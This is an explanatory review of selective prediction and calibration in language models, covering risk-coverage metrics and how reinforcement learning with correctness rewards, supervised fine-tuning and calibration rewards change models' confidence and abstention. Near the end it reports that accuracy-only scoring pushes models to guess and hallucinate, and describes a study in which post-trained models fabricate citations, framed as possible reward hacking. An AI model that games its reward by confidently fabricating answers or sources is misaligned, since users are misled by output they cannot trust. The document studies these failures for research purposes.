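# Post-training language models for correctness, calibration and selective prediction

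## What is selective prediction, and how is it measured?

In selective prediction, a model answers some questions and leaves the rest to a person or to a stronger, more expensive system. The idea comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or printed characters into categories. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which by default answer almost any question. Each answer gets a score for how much it should be trusted, and the system releases the answers with high scores and abstains on the others.

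Abstaining is useful because a wrong answer can do more harm than a deferral. Deferring a question to a person takes some of that person's time, but a wrong answer that nobody checks can affect a diagnosis or a contract. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names finance, healthcare and law as fields where an error is far worse than a deferral. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital triage with two equally accurate models. One gives low confidence to most of its mistakes, so a clinician reviews those cases. The other gives its mistakes the same high confidence as its correct answers, so a patient in mortal danger waits behind a routine case with the same label.

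Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The system withholds the 30 answers with the lowest confidence, 15 of which are wrong. The other 70 answers contain 5 mistakes, so the error rate drops from 20% to about 7%. But people must handle the 30 withheld questions, including 15 that the model got right. The share of questions answered (70%) is the coverage, and the error rate among those answers (about 7%) is the selective risk.

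The trade-off between risk and coverage depends on how many of the model's answers are right and on whether the wrong ones have the lowest confidence. Language models acquire much of both properties during training, which usually rewards correct answers and sometimes also rewards confidence that matches accuracy. Neither reward directly measures the trade-off.

C. K. Chow studied the option to decline in 1957, for machines that read characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, assuming fully known probability distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, recast the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and proved that requiring zero risk can force even a simple linear classifier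 to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this formulation to deep networks. They let the user set a target error rate instead of assigning penalties to errors and rejections, because such penalties are often hard to quantify, as with disengaging an autopilot. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that when the network answered, its top five guesses would omit the correct label at most 2% of the time. The network still answered almost 60% of the test images.

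### Post-training, rollouts and GRPO

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and eventually the rights of plant breeders. Post-training follows pretraining. Lambert divides it into instruction fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning on human judgements of which response is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is the newest of these and suits questions whose answers a program can check. In its basic form, the model receives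 a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

A rollout is one sampled response to a training question. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, so its reasoning, and often its answer, differs between attempts. A checker compares the final answer with the known one and gives the whole response a single number as its reward. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored well. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a rollout can differ from a reference solution at every token and still earn full reward. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no human wrote down, but a lucky guess also earns the same reward as a sound derivation. *ThinkPrior* (2026) identifies generating rollouts as a major use of resources in training.

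Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is the method that most of this work uses to turn rewards into changes in the model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce whatever beats the estimate. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average. The result is the group-relative advantage:

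$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. A positive advantage makes every token of that response more probable, and a negative one does the opposite. GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain from shifting these probabilities, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. RLVR keeps the group comparison but replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the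 answer.

If the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, although the rollouts take as much compute as any others. *EchoRL* (2026) reports that such groups become more common as training progresses. Under a reward of 1 or 0, two correct rollouts in the same group also get the same advantage, even if one states a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.3.

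### Where the confidence comes from

A confidence score is any number used to rank answers from most to least trusted. It doesn't have to be a probability. Four kinds matter most for language models, and they differ in how much compute and access to the model they require.

Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes as part of its response. Luo and colleagues, for example, prompt their models to write the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of the uncertainty and finally a confidence. A bare number adds a few tokens to the response, and the analysis adds more. Because the score is ordinary text, it is available even from a model offered only through a chat window. But the scores can be coarse. If a model writes 0.9 after half of its answers, no threshold can separate those answers from one another.

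The log-probability of the answer uses numbers that the model computes anyway. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the logarithms for the tokens of the answer $y$ to question $x$ add up to

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A summed log-probability near zero means that the model gave almost all its probability to each token in the answer. The sum falls as answers get longer, so a system may instead use the average per token or the probability of the least likely token. For a multiple-choice question, the score reduces to the probability of the chosen option, known as the maximum softmax probability. The score requires no extra computation, but the user needs access to token probabilities. Eusebi and colleagues say this score is often surprisingly competitive, but warn that it frequently stays high on wrong answers.

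Self-consistency requires more work. The system asks the model the same question several times and scores an answer by the share of samples that agree with it. If four out of five samples end in 42, the answer 42 gets a score of 0.8. Generating five complete responses takes a lot of compute for a model that reasons at length, and five samples allow only a few distinct scores. The system also needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but difficult for paragraphs.

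A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and predicts whether the answer is correct. Training one requires running the model on questions with known answers and marking the results. After that, scoring each new question takes little extra computation. Probes need access to the model's internals, so outside users cannot build one for a model whose weights are secret.

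Sampling more answers does not always help much. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied a model that either solves a question itself or delegates it to a stronger system. They compared several ways of making that choice on mathematics questions, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They measured macro F1, which averages how well a method identifies the questions the model can solve and how well it identifies the others; 1 is perfect. Using the probability of the least likely token in a single answer scored 0.76. Self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy, which groups five answers by meaning and measures how scattered the groups are, scored 0.75. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. Yang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO to make the choice before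 answering, and it scored 0.80 using about 151 tokens per question. In a separate comparison on the same model, a probe scored 0.71 and the trained model 0.85.

These figures come from one small model and one subject. They also concern whether the model can solve a question in at least one of five attempts, which is a looser target than whether a particular answer is right. Still, the gap between the one-answer and five-answer scores is too small to assume that the five-answer score is better.

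### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Suppose a model has answered $N$ questions, with confidence scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$. Let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The system chooses a threshold $\tau$ and releases every answer whose score is at least $\tau$. Coverage is the share of questions answered:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]$$

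The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Selective risk is the number of wrong answers released, divided by the number of answers released:

$$\mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces out the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into 100 categories. When the network answered for every photograph, its error rate was about 29%. When it answered only for the half it was most confident about, its error rate was about 6%. The right-hand end of the curve is always the model's ordinary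 error rate, because the system answers every input at full coverage, so confidence affects only the part of the curve to the left.

Comparing whole curves is clumsy, so Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the curve, AURC, as a measure of a confidence score. Sort the answers from most to least confident, and write $e_{(j)}$ for the error indicator of the $j$-th answer in that order. Then

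$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{(j)}.$$

$R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most trusted answers, and AURC is the average of $R_k$ over every possible coverage, so a lower AURC is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls AURC the foremost metric for selective classifiers and shows that it equals a reweighted error rate.

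For example, a model answers five questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Position by confidence | Answer | Coverage if the system stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.0 | 2/5 |

The AURC is the average of the last column, 0.197. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises. Here, adding the fourth answer, which is correct, lowers it from 1/3 to 1/4.

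Reordering the same five answers changes the AURC. If both mistakes are ranked last, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.13. If both are ranked first, the risks are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.713. Every order ends at a risk of 2/5 because reordering doesn't change which answers are wrong. For the same reason, even the best order has an AURC above zero. Geifman and colleagues call the difference between an order's AURC and this minimum the excess AURC, which is 0.067 for the original order. A random order has an expected risk of 2/5 at every coverage, and so an expected AURC of 0.4. More generally, a score that carries no information about correctness has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, so the error rate is a useful baseline for any reported AURC.

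Eusebi and colleagues tested pure reordering in nine language models. They kept each model's answers to multiple-choice questions and compared ranking them by maximum softmax probability with ranking them by a probe's score. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the probe cut AURC from 0.505 to 0.287. For DeepSeek-67B on the same test, it made AURC worse by 0.002. The gains were largest where the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to correctness.

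AURC averages over coverage levels that a given user may never choose. A hospital that will tolerate 5% errors cares about one region of the curve, and AURC can improve without any improvement in that region. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also report accuracy over the most confident 10%, 25% and 50% of answers.

A different summary isolates the order of the scores from the number of correct answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

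$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

The model answered three of the five questions correctly and two incorrectly, which gives six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. A model that gets only one question in ten right can still have an AUROC of 1 if it is most confident in its correct answers, but every answer it adds beyond 10% coverage will be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) notes that some researchers recommend AUROC because it does not favour models with higher overall accuracy. It also warns that a higher AUROC does not always bring a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage.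 AURC is more relevant for choosing between two models that will abstain in use, while AUROC helps explain why their AURCs differ.

### Calibration, and why rescaling leaves the order alone

Coverage, selective risk at a given coverage, AURC and AUROC all depend on the order of the scores and not on their values. Calibration concerns the values. Rabanser and Papernot state the standard definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if

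$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid s = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \in [0,1].$$

Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, in other words, 80% are right. No finite test can check this at every value of $t$, so the usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

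Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of ten percentage points across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

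$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is zero, which requires a confidence of 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This makes it attractive as a penalty during training.

To see how far apart order and values can be, give the five answers the confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Their average is 0.97, but only 60% of the answers are right. With two bins divided at 0.5, all five answers fall into the upper bin and ECE is 0.37. The Brier score is 0.369. Now subtract 0.37 from every confidence, which gives 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58. The average confidence matches the accuracy exactly. ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.232. AURC is 0.197 before and after, and AUROC is 0.83 before and after. (ECE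 is also sensitive to the bins. With ten bins of equal width instead of two, the adjusted scores have an ECE of 0.068.)

The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. The answers keep their order, so at each coverage the system releases the same answers and makes the same mistakes. Only the threshold changes, from 0.98 on the original scale to 0.61 on the adjusted one if the system releases the top two answers. Calibrated values help someone who wants to choose a threshold directly from the scale, for instance based on how harmful an error would be, but not someone who sets it by testing on questions with known answers.

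Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction of this kind, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. When Luo and colleagues applied it to verbalised confidence, where it acts on a single number per answer, selective performance did not change at all. Rabanser and Papernot show that when each question has several options, temperature scaling can reverse how two questions rank by confidence, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. The effect was small in their experiments on image classifiers, where temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but barely changed the risk-coverage trade-off.

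A calibrated score can even be worthless for selection. Eusebi and colleagues give the extreme case, a constant score equal to the model's accuracy. If each of the five answers gets a score of 0.6, ECE is 0, but a threshold can only release all five or none. If the system breaks the ties at random, the expected AURC is 0.4, about twice the 0.197 of the adjusted scores. The Brier score differs little, at 0.240 for the constant score and 0.232 for the scores that rank the answers usefully.

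## What does training for correct answers do to a model's confidence?

If a model answers $y$ and the known answer is $y^*$, the basic RLVR reward is

$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*],$$

where $\equiv$ means that the checker accepts the two as equivalent. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" earns as little as a wrong answer. If the response also states a confidence, that number does not enter the reward at all, so a wrong answer costs the same at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.05.

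Under this reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, and an abstention earns nothing. GRPO therefore discourages abstaining, and an abstention never gets a positive advantage, however hard the question. Suppose a model samples eight rollouts, of which one guesses right, six guess wrong and one abstains. The right guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstention and the wrong guesses each get −0.38. If every guess is wrong, all eight advantages are zero.

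Models trained only for correct answers nearly stop abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results for two models trained this way on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. On the hardest group, Qwen3-4B answered 21% correctly and abstained on 6%, while GPT-OSS-20B answered 17% correctly and abstained on 0.3%. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a different reward, also reports that a reward of 1 or 0 raised accuracy on short factual questions but eliminated abstention.

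### Why the stated confidence drifts

The effect on a written confidence is less direct. Suppose the model writes its confidence $q$ after its answer. By then the answer has already determined the reward. The advantage $A$ of a correct response therefore pushes up whatever confidence the model happened to write, high or low. Averaged over all the confidences the model could have written after that answer, these pushes cancel:

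$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid x, y)\bigr] = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_q \pi_\theta(q \mid x, y) = 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(q \mid x, y)$ for the probability that it writes $q$ after giving answer $y$ to question $x$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all $q$, so changing the weights cannot change their sum. On average, therefore, the reward does not raise the model's confidence after right answers or lower it after wrong ones.

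The model's confidence still changes during training, for two reasons. Each update uses a handful of rollouts rather than the average over all of them, so it can shift the confidence by chance. The weights that produce the confidence also produce the reasoning and the answer, so changing them to get more answers right changes the confidence too. If the confidence ends up too high, the reward doesn't correct it.

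In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence after training it for correct answers. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so a well-calibrated model would often be unsure. Irrelevant text brought each question's total to eight paragraphs. During training the model wrote only its reasoning and its answer, and the researchers asked for its confidence only when they evaluated it. They also trained a separate copy on 15,000 mathematics problems.

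| Training data | Test questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
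| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar datasets | Base | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar datasets | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |

After RLVR, the model's ECE fell on the subjects it trained on. On HotpotQA, it fell because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. The HotpotQA model's scores are consistent with writing a confidence of 1, or very close to it, after nearly every answer. A model that always writes 1 has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.5. On HotpotQA, the trained model had an error rate of 37%, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the unfamiliar datasets, its error rate was 46%, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46.

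The change in confidence is clearer on the unfamiliar datasets, because accuracy there stayed almost the same. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the base model's average confidence on these datasets was at most about 0.93. RLVR appears to have raised it to nearly 1.

Such a constant score is useless for selection, but the base model's written confidence was barely better, with an AUROC of 0.54. RLVR therefore failed to produce a good ranking here, rather than ruining an existing one.

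The model had never practised stating a confidence, which may have made the test unfair. Damani and colleagues partly addressed this by prompting the same model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. ECE improved from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar datasets, so a better prompt recovers only some of the lost calibration. Training with a calibration term in the reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA. Confidence can also be measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens. This score was about as overconfident as the written number, with an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked the same HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72.

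### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Token probabilities differ from a written confidence in one important way: the reward acts on them directly. Imagine many questions with two options, where A is right 60% of the time, B is right 40% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which case it is. If the model chooses A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a,$$

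which is highest at $a = 1$. Reinforcement learning therefore favours complete certainty in an answer that is wrong four times in ten. Supervised fine-tuning instead shows the model the correct answers and minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gives them:

$$-0.6\log a - 0.4\log(1-a).$$

This is lowest at $a = 0.6$, the true frequency.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that minimising cross-entropy fits a model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data, so they are calibrated if the data represent the task. Methods such as PPO and GRPO instead move probability towards responses with a positive advantage, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. Xie and colleagues expect much the same from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and widens the gap between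 them. Earlier work had already found overconfidence after training on human preferences. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the written confidence of such models was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Xie and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen3-4B with seven datasets. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Supervised fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable. But Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO, so the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model after reinforcement learning. It does not show whether supervised fine-tuning would have preserved good calibration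 from the start. The training data also included the question about the model's own answer, so the improvement was not simply a by-product of learning to answer.

When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

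A comparison by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, shows the price of choosing one method over the other. They trained three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and on labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. GRPO was about three percentage points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on average. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, were:

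| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 |

GRPO seems to have improved calibration a little, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to higher accuracy. Nearly all the confidence scores stayed close to 1.

Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for the cause by sampling 64 responses per question from the models before fine-tuning. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. The conclusion was already in the reasoning, and the answer token just copied it. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce. Even if such responses had been common, a reward of 1 or 0 would not have been higher for them.

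Some of the difference in ECE between the supervised and GRPO models probably comes from the written reasoning rather than the training objective. The supervised models answered without written reasoning, so the probability of their answer token reflected the whole decision. The GRPO models reasoned first, so the same score reflected only the last step.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

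Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, avoid that problem by having every model reason and by measuring confidence at three stages. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. They trained the first on correct solutions written by a larger model and the second using GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0. For the third, they used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. Their confidence score measured how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were on a few tokens.

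A model's confidence before any reasoning should be higher for problems it will go on to solve. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC of this initial confidence averaged 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the starting model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after distillation. Random scores would give 0.5, so on all four test sets the model trained with reinforcement learning was usually more confident about problems it went on to fail. Its scores still carried information, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.68. A system that rejected the problems with the lowest initial confidence would have rejected the easier ones.

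During reasoning, the system can use the score to identify solutions that are going badly and stop them early. Supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest gains on two sets of competition problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with only 30% of the token budget. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain, from 21.6% to 25.1% at half the budget, and most of that gain disappeared under stricter stopping.

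After reasoning the ranking of the methods changed again. Li and colleagues combined many complete solutions to each problem, either by taking the most common answer or by first discarding all but the 10% with the highest average confidence:

| Training | Most common answer overall | Most common answer among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |
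| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the model trained with reinforcement learning gained from the filter. Early in its solutions, right and wrong attempts had nearly the same confidence. Once the model had committed to an approach, many wrong attempts fell into a low-confidence tail. After distillation, wrong attempts were more confident than right ones late in the solution. Calculating confidence from only the last 40% of each solution and keeping the most confident 5% of attempts raised the reinforcement-learning result to 63.5%.

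These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning simply destroys confidence information. They are consistent with the finding of overconfidence, because confidence can be too high everywhere and still be higher for correct solutions. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly find severe overconfidence after on-policy distillation, the method whose confidence before reasoning was best ordered in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

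How much this helps selective prediction is less certain. Choosing among several solutions to one problem requires confidence to rank those solutions well, whereas abstaining requires it to rank answers across different problems. More than half of the average gain from filtering came from one of the four test sets, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. The experiment tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only on mathematics.

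### Do benchmarks reward guessing too?

Developers also choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks score answers as the RLVR reward does, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods when they are unsure. The paper proves that, whatever a model believes, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them would score 1, so at least one has a positive probability of being right, and its expected score is therefore above 0.

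"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks used on four popular leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show how much this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

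| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions (its coverage) and got 57% of those answers wrong (its selective risk), while o4-mini answered 97% and got 79% of those wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini almost always answered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini had originally scored higher because it guessed more often.

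They next tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy, but with a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

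Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention some credit $t$. A model should then answer only when its probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$, so a credit of 0.75 requires more than 75% confidence. Deducting $L = t/(1-t)$ points per error and giving nothing for abstaining produces the same threshold. Stating the rule improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state such a threshold.

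The argument is about benchmarks, which are not training rewards. Kalai and colleagues connect it to training by pointing out that developers use benchmark scores to select data, architectures and algorithms. In the recorded talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their co-author Vempala applies the argument directly to post-training, which he says penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal to an earlier version of the paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that language models make false statements because of their architecture, not because of incentives. They say that a model must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect which words tend to occur together rather than knowledge. They conclude that only an outside system can decide when to abstain. As evidence, they offer their Licensing Oracle, which checks claims against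 a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. In their tests, it let no false answers through.

The oracle shows that outside checks work where the store covers the claim, but this doesn't rule out an effect from incentives. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini produced such responses far more often than o4-mini until the scoring rule changed. Token probabilities are also related to correctness, since they ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.8 in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The two sides disagree less about the origin of errors than the rebuttal suggests. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining alone produces some errors. If a fact such as a stranger's birthday appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model will often get facts of that kind wrong. A better scoring rule can't supply those facts, but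 it can make admitting ignorance score better than guessing.

Outside controlled training runs, it is harder to establish whether rewards cause models to make things up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. This did not happen, even after he added three more models. He notes that post-trained models may be better at following an instruction to provide citations, and that separating this from the effect of the reward would require changing the reward during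 training.

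## What does training for calibrated confidence achieve?

Under RLVR, a model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward. Damani and colleagues add it to the reward in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the response earns

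$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The first term is the RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier penalty for that one answer. A right answer therefore earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | −0.903 |

Training for calibrated confidence lets GRPO learn from groups of rollouts that gave no training signal under RLVR. Two correct rollouts with confidences of 0.95 and 0.3 no longer get the same advantage. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the one with the lowest confidence gets a positive advantage.

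### The best confidence is the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected score is largest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ of being right, where it is $p^2$. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.20. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model can't gain by giving one.

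However, RLCR gives the model less incentive to be right on hard questions. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under RLVR, either improvement adds 0.1. A guess with a 5% chance of being right still has a positive expected reward (0.0025), so RLCR teaches the model to guess with low confidence rather than abstain. A confidence threshold can then filter out the guess.

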